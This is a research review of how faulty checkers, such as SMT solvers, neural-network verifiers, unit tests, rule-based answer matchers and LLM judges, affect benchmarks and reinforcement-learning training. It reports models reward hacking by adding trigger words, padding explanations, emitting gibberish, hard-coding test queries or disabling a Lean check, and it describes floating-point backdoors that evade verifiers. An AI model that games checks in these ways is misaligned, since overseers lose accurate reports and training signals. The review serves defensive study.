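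The counts also overstate what a submitter could exploit. If the checker asks the solver whether a program can crash, only a wrong "unsatisfiable" leads it to accept a program that can. A wrong "satisfiable" just causes a false alarm, but the counts include both. The submitter also needs a program that makes the checker generate a formula the solver gets wrong. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, used AI agents to build verified checkers for solver answers and to test existing tools. The tests exposed wrong "unsatisfiable" answers in several solvers. For example, Z3 wrongly reported that no subset $B$ of $\{0,1,2,3\}$ contains 0 and gives $B\cup B$ four members, although $B=\{0,1,2,3\}$ does. None of the SMT solver bugs Philipp reports could arise from the program-verification queries in the study, which, for instance, never use finite sets.

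Fixing bugs helps only approvers who update their solver. Developers had fixed 685 of the 819 confirmed bugs that OpFuzz found by the time Winterer and colleagues published their results. If an approver keeps an old version, submitters can use the public bug reports to find formulas that it gets wrong. Most of the *Once4All* bugs, however, affected only development versions of the solvers, although three in Z3 had existed for more than six years.

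### Valid proofs about a different network

One bug that Philipp found made Sundance, a solver that outputs proofs, ignore commands that mark some assumptions as temporary. Sundance answered "unsatisfiable" because of a contradiction in an assumption that no longer applied, and a verified proof checker accepted its proof. The proof was correct, but for a different problem from the one in the input file.

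Neural-network verifiers have a similar gap in what they model. Such a verifier is meant to prove, for instance, that no small change to an image will alter the label a network gives it. Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a deployed network rounds after every operation. The 32-bit floating-point numbers in common use can represent $2^{24}=16{,}777{,}216$ but not $16{,}777{,}217$. Adding 1 to $2^{24}$ and then subtracting $2^{24}$ therefore gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

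Someone who designs the network can turn this into a switch. Let one part of the network compute

$$s=(1+2^{24})-2^{24},$$

and let another part add $1000\cdot\max(0,\,m-s)$ to the score of a wrong label, where $m$ is 1 if a small mark appears in the corner of the image and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, $s$ is 1, the added term is always zero, and a proof that the mark has no effect is valid. On a machine that adds from left to right, $s$ is 0 and the mark changes the label.

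In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the machine's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The researchers distinguish theoretical soundness, which means correctly bounding the exact output, from practical soundness, which means correctly bounding the output of the deployed network. Some verifiers achieve theoretical soundness by accounting carefully for their own rounding, but this gives no guarantee about rounding in the deployed network.

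A verifier's rounding can also cause errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) attacked MIPVerify, which in theory always gives the right answer. They designed networks whose weights caused rounding errors in the verifier, so it missed inputs that changed the label. They also used these errors to hide a backdoor, a trigger that changes the network's output on demand. Adding tiny random changes to the weights stopped the attack, but the researchers expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

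All these attacks require control over the network's design. Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that ordinarily trained networks can be vulnerable too. They looked for images on which the verifier's claim held so narrowly that a small rounding error could break it. They then found altered images that the network mislabeled, although the verifier had supposedly proved that no such images existed.

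A benchmark can't reveal this gap if it also defines the right answer in exact arithmetic, because it would count the faulty proofs as successes. A fail-closed rule doesn't help either, as with other unmodeled cases. Modeling the arithmetic of the deployed machine would close the gap, but it makes verification harder and requires knowing which machine will run the network.

### Incorrect patches that pass the tests

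SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software issues from GitHub, with tests that decide whether a proposed patch resolves each one. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had the model Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately incorrect patches for 49 tasks. With one attempt per task, an incorrect patch passed the tests on 9 tasks (18.4%). After two more rounds, in which the model used the logs of its failures, the count rose to 14, first reported by Rajan as 28.5%. *Checking the Checkers* repeats both figures.

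Rajan later corrected the result. On three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed used the reference fix, so they were not incorrect. That leaves 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%. Depending on which rounds the three came from, the corrected rate for one attempt is between 12% and 18%, and the extra rounds added between two and five tasks. A patch that behaves differently from the reference may also be a valid alternative. Counting only patches that misbehave on inputs described in the issue lowers the rate to 8.2%.

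A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on many more tasks. It averaged 57.8% of tasks per run, or about 28 of 49, when it saw 30 lines of the reference patch, and 32.0% when it did not. The rate therefore depends on the attacker's ability and information as well as the quality of the tests, and each figure is a lower bound on the share of tasks with exploitable tests.

Over three runs, the better-informed attacker succeeded at least once on 35 tasks. If it had the same 57.8% chance of success on every task in each run, it would have succeeded at least once on about 45. The tasks evidently differ, with the attacker defeating some test suites nearly every time and repeatedly failing against others. A single attempt misses some weak test suites, but the average success rate alone isn't enough to calculate how many. Three failed attempts don't show that a task is safe either. Even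 if each attempt had a 63% chance of success, three in a row would fail 5% of the time, and a training run may make hundreds of attempts at the same task.

The attacks also worked on newer benchmarks, though much more often on some than on others. Rajan gave Sonnet 5.5 one attempt without the tests and one with them, and confirmed each successful attack with an extra test or a corrected grader. The model broke 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, although that benchmark's developers had spent 404 hours repairing it. One of the model's patches was supposed to rewrite database queries, but consisted of a table with the 16 queries in the tests. The model also broke 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, another software benchmark, and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, including one where it disabled a check in Lean.

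A failed attack is weak evidence that a checker is reliable. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results, an AI agent with an hour per task failed to defeat the grader on any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted the reference answers for 40 tasks in simple ways, such as rescaling numbers or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted answers that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when all the locations were missing. The agent had finished four of these five tasks without defeating the grader.

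Deliberate attacks show what the tests allow, which may differ from what models submit when they are trying to solve the task. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. This is a lower bound, because the review was strict and left 15 cases undecided. The 12 patches came from 8 of the 103 tasks that remained after already repaired tasks were excluded. If the repaired tasks were the nine that the attacker had broken, which seems likely from the numbers, the attacker had missed all eight of these tasks.

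Other evidence suggests that ordinary submissions contain more errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generates plausible but incorrect patches that pass SWE-bench's tests, then writes new tests to reject them. It distinguishes coverage gaps, where the tests never run the affected code, from semantic blind spots, where they run it but don't check the behavior that matters. According to Rajan, the strengthened tests rejected 19.7% of the AI agents' patches that had passed the original ones. Some of the rejected patches may be valid, so this figure may overstate the error rate. The 0.9% on DeepSWE is biased toward understating it, and the two benchmarks have different tests, so the figures aren't interchangeable.

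### Reward checkers and how quickly feedback finds their bugs

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray applied fuzzing to the programs that supply rewards in RLVR. He planted bugs in three small checkers and ran each one on generated outputs. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of wrong math answers, 87% of wrong tool calls (structured requests to another program, such as to send an email) and 56% of wrong programs. These rates depend on the bugs and test cases Ray chose, so they are not estimates for checkers in general.

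His results for an existing checker are more informative. The open-source program math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers (17%) that his stricter rules counted as wrong. It accepted all ten answers of one type, in which the correct number appears in the text but not as a marked final answer, and none of the other 50. Whether this is an error depends on the format the task requires, but the pattern supports the claim about optimized artifacts because a model could raise its acceptance rate by adopting that style of answer.

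Language models that act as judges have similar weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when a single symbol or a stock opening phrase replaced the answer, the average false-acceptance rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Searching each judge's own output distribution for effective tokens raised the rate above 90% in 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations. Realistic versions of that attack reached at most 58% on Llama-based judges and 23% on judges based on Qwen and Gemma.

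Ray also measured how many attempts a search guided only by the reward needs to find a wrong answer that passes. With the faulty math checker, it needed at most two attempts in 94 of 100 trials and at most four in all of them. A longer search, which kept and modified the answers with the highest rewards, reached an average reward of 0.97, but only 15% of its answers were correct.

These searches chose from a fixed pool of answer templates that already included some exploits. They show that feedback quickly steers the search toward an exploit once one is available, but not how often a language model would write one during ordinary training. The same limit applies to the fuzzers, which generate strange formulas on purpose, and to the attacks on SWE-bench, where the prompt asks for an incorrect patch. Nearly all the error rates that *Checking the Checkers* collected from 58 studies come from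 fixed sets of outputs. The review suggests that such audits may understate how often a model in training produces exploitable false acceptances, but it found no study that measured this directly.

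## Training experiments with errors planted in the checker

To test whether a model finds a checker's errors during ordinary training, researchers take a task where a program can compute the true reward, plant a known error in the checker, and train the model on that checker's verdicts. They also score the model with the correct checker to see when the two rewards diverge.

### How verdicts become updates

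Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes a group of answers to each question, the checker gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer gets an advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If only one answer in a group of four passes, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The advantage depends only on the checker's verdicts, so a wrong answer that the checker accepts gets the same 1.73 as a correct one.

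A checker that scores every answer 0.3 too low does no harm, because the formula subtracts the mean. If all answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Random errors and errors with a trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract short lists of decimal numbers. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions, with four answers to each. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% of answers right and OLMo 16.2%. These are the results on new questions afterwards:

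| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects any answer with a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
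| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen lost 3.4 points when the checker passed a random half of all wrong answers. It lost 21 or 85 points, depending on the word, when the checker passed every answer that contained one particular word.

Learning to include the trigger word changed how the models answered. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. In one example, the right answer was 79.637 and the made-up output was −33.054. Once nearly every answer contains the trigger, nearly every answer passes, so the advantages vanish and true accuracy stays at the level the new habit produced.

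Wrongly rejecting answers that contained a trigger did much less damage, because the model can learn to avoid the trigger. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

The harm from "python" also depended on how reliably the word worked. When it got answers accepted 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen started to collapse and recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. This is consistent with the average reward for each strategy. A made-up answer with the word earns 0.8 or 0.5 on average, while doing the arithmetic earns about 0.2 at first and can rise above 0.85, so it overtakes the trick late in training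 at 80% and early at 50%.

Using a correct checker for one training step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model kept the trigger word and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then passed every output and provided no training signal, so any further learning came from the correct checker.

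### What decides whether a model adopts a trigger

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with two quantities, both measured on the untrained model. Initial frequency is the share of outputs that contain the trigger. Conditional advantage is the average advantage of those outputs under the correct checker,

$$C(t)=\operatorname{mean}\{A^*(y) : y \text{ contains } t\},$$

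where $t$ is the trigger and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of output $y$ computed from true rewards. Suppose half the answers in every group are correct, so that correct answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. If answers with a certain phrase are correct 60% of the time, the phrase has a conditional advantage of 0.2.

They then trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

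| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with correct work stall training whether they are common or rare, because the model picks up the phrase as it learns to answer correctly. A common phrase associated with wrong answers ruins the model. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase associated with wrong answers usually disappears as the model learns the arithmetic, and does no harm.

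*Checking the Checkers* summarizes this as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. The product is most negative for the phrase that caused a collapse, but the loss can't be proportional to it. The products for the four phrases, from top to bottom, are 0.033, 0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, and the phrase that did no harm lies between two that did. The review also attributes the failure of the half-reliable trigger to its low conditional advantage, but by the definition above, conditional advantage depends only on true rewards, so making the faulty checker less reliable doesn't change it.

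"Let me verify" was rare only by comparison. At 5.9%, it would have appeared about 15 times in the first batch of 256 answers, so the model had plenty of chances to learn it. The earlier condition, that an optimizer must produce the trigger often enough to learn it, is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The trigger must also spread before honest work becomes the better strategy.

The same reasoning applies to timeouts under a fail-open rule, which accepts any program whose check times out. If many of a model's early programs time out and these are wrong more often than the rest, we would expect a collapse. If timeouts are rarer and occur mostly in bad programs, the timeouts should fade. Egashira and colleagues did not plant timeouts, so this is an extrapolation from words to running times.

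Models seem to take longer to find triggers that are less related to the task. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment with eight biases planted in language-model judges. Models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

A checker's overall error rate is not enough to predict how its errors will affect training. Egashira and colleagues show this with two checkers that accept near misses. One accepts any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, and the other accepts near misses only above it or only below it. The one-sided checker makes fewer errors on any set of answers, but training against it gave worse results, particularly for OLMo. It seems to have pushed the model steadily toward overestimates or underestimates.

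A checker that ruins one model can leave another unharmed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that error had no effect. With the "Certainly" error, it did worse than the base model. A 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo behaved much like the small models over 250 steps. All the planted errors were simple rules about the output, whereas a real test suite can have several interacting faults that also depend on the question.

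### Explanations with an exactly computable score

The arithmetic experiments score only the final answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can also score the model's reasons. A list of rules allows or blocks actions by an AI agent, such as sending an email, depending on ten features, including the user's role, the login level and whether the message contains personal data. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough to compute every decision in advance. The model sees one combination, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision.

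A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values determines the decision regardless of the other features' values, and minimal if no smaller subset of it is sufficient. The exact checker, called the oracle, lists every minimal sufficient set. Precision $P$ is the share of features cited in the explanation that belong to at least one of these sets. Recall $R$ is the largest share of any one of these sets that the explanation covers. The true reward is $2PR/(P+R)$, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision word.

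The researchers built seven faulty checkers and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against each for 150 steps. The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on held-out rule lists, and training against the oracle raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. A checker counts as generous here if its scores are too high on average, and strict if they are too low.

| Faulty checker | Leaning | Selection error | True reward after training |
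|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: ignores irrelevant features | generous | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only: no precision term | generous | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: looks for the decision word | generous | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Noise: misreads each feature 15% of the time | strict | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse: confuses related features | generous | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale: lacks one of the rules | strict | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
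| Judge: a language model finds the cited features | strict | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Under the sufficiency checker, the reported reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features, only three of which mattered. It included a complete minimal set, so its recall was 1, its precision 3/8 and its true reward 0.55. The sufficiency checker gave it 1.00, because adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. The explanations didn't get longer, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the change. Training with the recall-only checker led to the same padding.

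The outcome-only checker failed because nearly every explanation contained the right decision word. All the answers in a group usually passed, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The noisy checker kept producing updates, but many were in the wrong direction, and the explanations became rambling and inconsistent. The last three checkers did little or no harm. By the end of training, the stale one scored explanations more than 0.3 too low on average, but it mostly ranked them correctly, and the group comparison depends mainly on ranking.

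### An audit of rankings before training

Selection error is the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, counting a tie as half. It can be measured without a trained model. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations with known citations for 60 combinations of features. Some were faithful, some were partial, and some were padded with every feature. Others gave only the decision, gave the wrong decision, or gave irrelevant reasons.

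The researchers first audited the checkers before any training, using one fixed rule list. The selection error was 0.208 for the sufficiency checker and 0.504 for the outcome-only checker, which is no better than chance. The figures in the table come from a second audit, on the rule lists used in training. The researchers ran it after the first set of training runs and before the replications.

The judge was a useful test because it overrated the model's explanations at the start of training, 0.884 against a true 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the model to exploit it. But the audit indicated that the judge's rankings were mostly sound, and the one training run with it ended level with the oracle runs.

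This success doesn't show that typical-case statistics still apply. The audit used constructed explanations, including padded ones, and the sufficiency checker cannot detect padding. Without the padded examples, the audit would probably have rated that checker much better. The audit predicts the damage from exploits the auditor has thought of, or similar ones, but gives little information about others.

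### Generous and strict errors

For the first set of runs, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the loss of true reward, compared with training on the oracle, as

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where $s$ is selection error and $u$ is the share of steps that produced an update. The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for generous checkers and 0.77 for strict ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives $1.81\times0.209\times0.547=0.207$, and the measured loss was 0.204. It underestimates the loss from the outcome-only checker by about half.

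Their explanation is that a checker that is too generous gives too much reward to some behavior the model can reach, so the model produces that behavior more often and gets more undeserved reward. A checker that is too strict withholds reward from good work, which wastes part of the training signal but doesn't steer the model toward the wrong behavior. Egashira and colleagues' results with "python" and with English answers fit this explanation.

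In the first set of runs, though, the asymmetry depends on the factor $u$. The sufficiency checker and the 15% noise have similar selection errors and caused similar total damage, about 0.2 each, but the sufficiency checker did so in fewer updates. Without $u$, the same 13 runs give coefficients of 0.60 for generous checkers and 0.76 for strict ones, the reverse order.

The replication, which used a new PyTorch implementation, provides stronger evidence. The sufficiency checker reduced performance by 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs, and the recall-only checker reduced it by 0.122, while the 15% noise reduced it by only 0.018 and 0.012. The ratio between the fitted coefficients was 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the difference is fairly well supported but its size is not.

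When a checker's errors are random, the evidence is mixed on whether accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones does more harm. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, accepting half of all wrong answers at random hurt Qwen slightly more than rejecting half of all correct ones, but for OLMo the rejections were clearly worse. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments on code where wrongful acceptances did more harm, and Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school math problems that found the opposite. The case for preferring strict checkers is therefore strongest where the model can learn what triggers the error.

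### What did not replicate

The sufficiency checker did some damage in all ten PyTorch runs, and the damage exceeded two standard errors in seven. But it ranged from only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations, including the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision and longer training, but none accounted for the difference. The amount of damage therefore can't be predicted from the selection error alone, even for the same task and base model.

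One comparison suggests that a model must be fairly competent before it can exploit the checker. Phi-3.5-mini lost a negligible 0.017 with the sufficiency checker, but 0.087 after more supervised training on good explanations. Similar extra training didn't make Qwen lose more, so the effect looks more like a threshold than a steady trend.

No model in the study had more than about 4 billion parameters; an 8-billion-parameter one ran out of memory on the researchers' 16 GB processor. Results from such small models are weak evidence of how thoroughly a frontier model would exploit the same checkers. The researchers also converted 14 public access policies into the same format. The audit gave similar results on these policies, but they were simpler and the model already explained them well, so most training steps produced no update, and none of the measured losses was distinguishable from zero.

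### Why other studies find noise tolerable

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they added noise by inverting every test result for all 16 programs in some groups. The average score late in training was 89.0% without noise. It stayed within 1 point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, and was 2.0 points lower with 30% inverted. There were few runs, and at 20% noise the 95% interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. The best scores fell by 8 points at 40% noise and by 30 points at 50%.

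The mathematics explains most of this. Inverting a group replaces each reward $r_i$ with $1-r_i$, which reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i+p(-A_i)=(1-2p)A_i.$$

At 20% noise, the signal keeps its correct direction and 60% of its strength. Noise applied to each program separately can change the order of programs within a group, and it did more harm. At a 10% rate, inverting the overall results of programs lowered Qwen's best score by 3.6 points, and inverting individual test results lowered it by 4.6.

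In all these versions, a fresh random draw determines which results are inverted. A program's wording and method don't affect its chance of an undeserved pass, so the model can't learn a way to exploit the errors. Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots in a checker.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general theory of random errors. In it, the outcome of training depends on $J$, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which is the same $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ as before. If $J$ is positive, training drives out wrong answers, and the errors mainly change how fast this happens. If $J$ is zero, the process drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over.

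A trigger breaks this prediction because it lets the model change $J$. The checker accepts every answer that contains "python", right or wrong, so $J$ is zero among those answers. If 2% of wrong answers contain the word at first and the checker is otherwise perfect, $J$ starts at 0.98. It falls to zero once training has led the model to put the word in every answer, so the initial measurement is accurate only for the untrained model.

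Other studies of random errors roughly fit the theory. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the checker inverted its verdicts on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Correct answers then pass on 60% of questions and wrong answers on the other 40%, so answering correctly is still the better strategy. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% noise, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

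The update rule matters too. In the first version of Arunkumar and colleagues' training method, which didn't limit the size of updates, the 15% noise reduced true reward to 0.083. With a limit and a few other changes, true reward ended at 0.678. The first version was fragile even without the noise, since one run with the oracle itself fell to 0.401.

Wrong answer keys are another fixed error, because a wrong key stays wrong every time its question comes up. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment that used the model's own mistakes as the wrong keys. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The damage grew steadily with the error rate, as one would expect if no single habit gets wrong answers accepted on every question.

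Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. These judges' errors can depend on how a program is written. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2% while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 87.1%, close to the 90.0% reached by training on real test results. They did only one training run with each judge and didn't identify a trick behind the smaller judge's decline in true score, so that decline may or may not be exploitation.

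## Training experiments and audits with checkers in real use

Several groups have also trained models against checkers built for real use, whose flaws nobody planted, and compared the rewards with a stricter standard. False acceptances usually multiplied during training, but in the most carefully controlled experiment they did not. The outcome seems to depend on whether a single trick works on many tasks.

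### Lists of labels instead of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and gives each train's direction. The model has to write a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the model's output to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every direction is correct. A bare list such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west" also passes, although it doesn't explain the directions.

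The researchers find these lists by checking each output again after renaming all the trains and cars. Colors and other attributes stay the same, so a real rule still works, but a list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never passed with a list. The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, did so repeatedly. Across all models, 40 such outputs came from the ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some outputs looked like rules but were still lists, because they said that a train goes east if it contains one of several named cars. Auditing the checker on GPT-4o's answers would have revealed no false acceptances of this kind.

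These models differ in much more than RLVR, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Helff and colleagues isolated it better by training two copies of the same model, one with the usual checker and one with the renaming check. The gap between the two scores stayed near zero with the renaming check, but with the usual checker it opened partway through training and kept widening. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gap appeared around step 250 and reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500.

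### Answer checkers and language-model judges

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied checkers that compare a math answer with a reference answer. Rule-based checkers use handwritten rules to decide whether two expressions are equal. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They wrongly rejected answers more often when the models were stronger, because stronger models can solve harder problems, whose answers the rules often misjudge.

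Language models recognize more of the correct answers than rules do, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker in which a small language model rechecks answers that the rules reject. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against two versions of the hybrid, one with the small model as released and one with it fine-tuned for checking. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard of correctness.

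| Second-opinion model | As released | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its acceptances that are correct | 68% | 73% |
| Share of correct answers it accepts | 49% | 62% |
| Accepts empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Accepts gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers with a misleading opening | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Exploited during training | no | from about step 450 |
| Best average score of the trained Qwen model | 57.3 | 55.6 |

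The fine-tuned version was more accurate on ordinary answers but worse as a reward. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment fell steeply. The Qwen model had started to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The fine-tuned version accepted gibberish half as often as the released version, so a test with gibberish would have favored it, yet gibberish was one of the two tricks that worked against it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their Qwen model was too weak to exploit the released version. If they are right, a stronger model might have succeeded, and the clean training run doesn't show that the released version is safe.

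The attack tests better predicted the training results for another checker, xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted at most 1.1% of the wrong answers in each of the six attack categories in the main comparison, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's during training. But *Checking the Checkers* cites a process reward model (one that scores individual reasoning steps) that resisted gradient-based attacks and was still exploited in training.

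Whether a training run exploits its judge also depends on chance. The same review describes ten training runs on math problems with the same kind of judge, differing only in their random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which became dominant within about 170 steps. A single run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

An otherwise strict checker can still be exploited through free text. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark where AI agents use simulated phone apps. Its checker compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference. It requires exact matches for items such as contact IDs and uses a language-model judge for free text. In one case, code-like strings overwhelmed the judge. The published checker includes checks against such tricks. On 450 hand-labeled runs, it agreed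 with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct, compared with 72% and 53% for a language-model judge alone. These figures describe the kinds of runs people labeled, which may not include a string that an agent finds later.

An audit can at least test the judge on each attack in the form it will take during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) does this by measuring how often each judge accepts known hacking strings under the same prompt and settings later used to compute the reward.

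### Rubrics

Developers often grade answers to open-ended questions with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria such as "mentions the risk of infection". A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with two judges. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the stricter standard.

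Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit and counted those that all three panel members rejected. These are the weighted shares:

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

This share can rise simply because a model has already made most of the real improvements available to it, so random mistakes by the judge make up more of the new credits. But GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising after the panel's had leveled off, so undeserved credit was also building up. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Medical runs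 that trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter models with the weaker judge followed the same pattern as the smaller model. Each setup had only one training run.

Before training, the researchers also audited the judges on answers from the model they were about to train. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%. The audit ranked the judges correctly, but the weaker judge's error rates were only two to four times as high in the audit, and it made about seven times as many of these errors in training. The comparison is rough because the audit used the panel's majority vote, while the later count required all three members to reject.

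A better judge does not fix a bad rubric. This is an unmodeled case, since the judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on verified correctness or the absence of something undesirable.

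### An experiment where false acceptances did not grow

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how naturally weak unit tests affect training. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, rewarding five copies with the original tests and five with the extra ones. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the predictions and the analysis before collecting the data.

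On 292 held-out problems, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained with the original tests. The upper confidence limit for the gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The weaker original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, which made the training figures look better, but they did not measurably harm the model.

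The share of rewarded programs that were false acceptances also barely changed, going from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% late, a difference within the margin of error. Two other model families, DeepSeek and Llama, showed no growth either, and in one the share fell slightly. Zhang then ran both for 800 steps under a second preregistered plan and again found no growth. The evidence is fairly strong for DeepSeek, but the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

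Before training, Zhang had drawn 16 programs per problem from each untrained model. A problem's leakiness is the share of programs passing its original tests that fail the extra ones. The overall rate for the Qwen model was 15.3%, close to the later rate in training. Problems' leakiness before training also predicted their false acceptances during training. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.80, where 1 means both rank the problems in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

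| Model | Spearman correlation | Excess of false acceptances on leaky problems | Share of false acceptances that were really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 48% |
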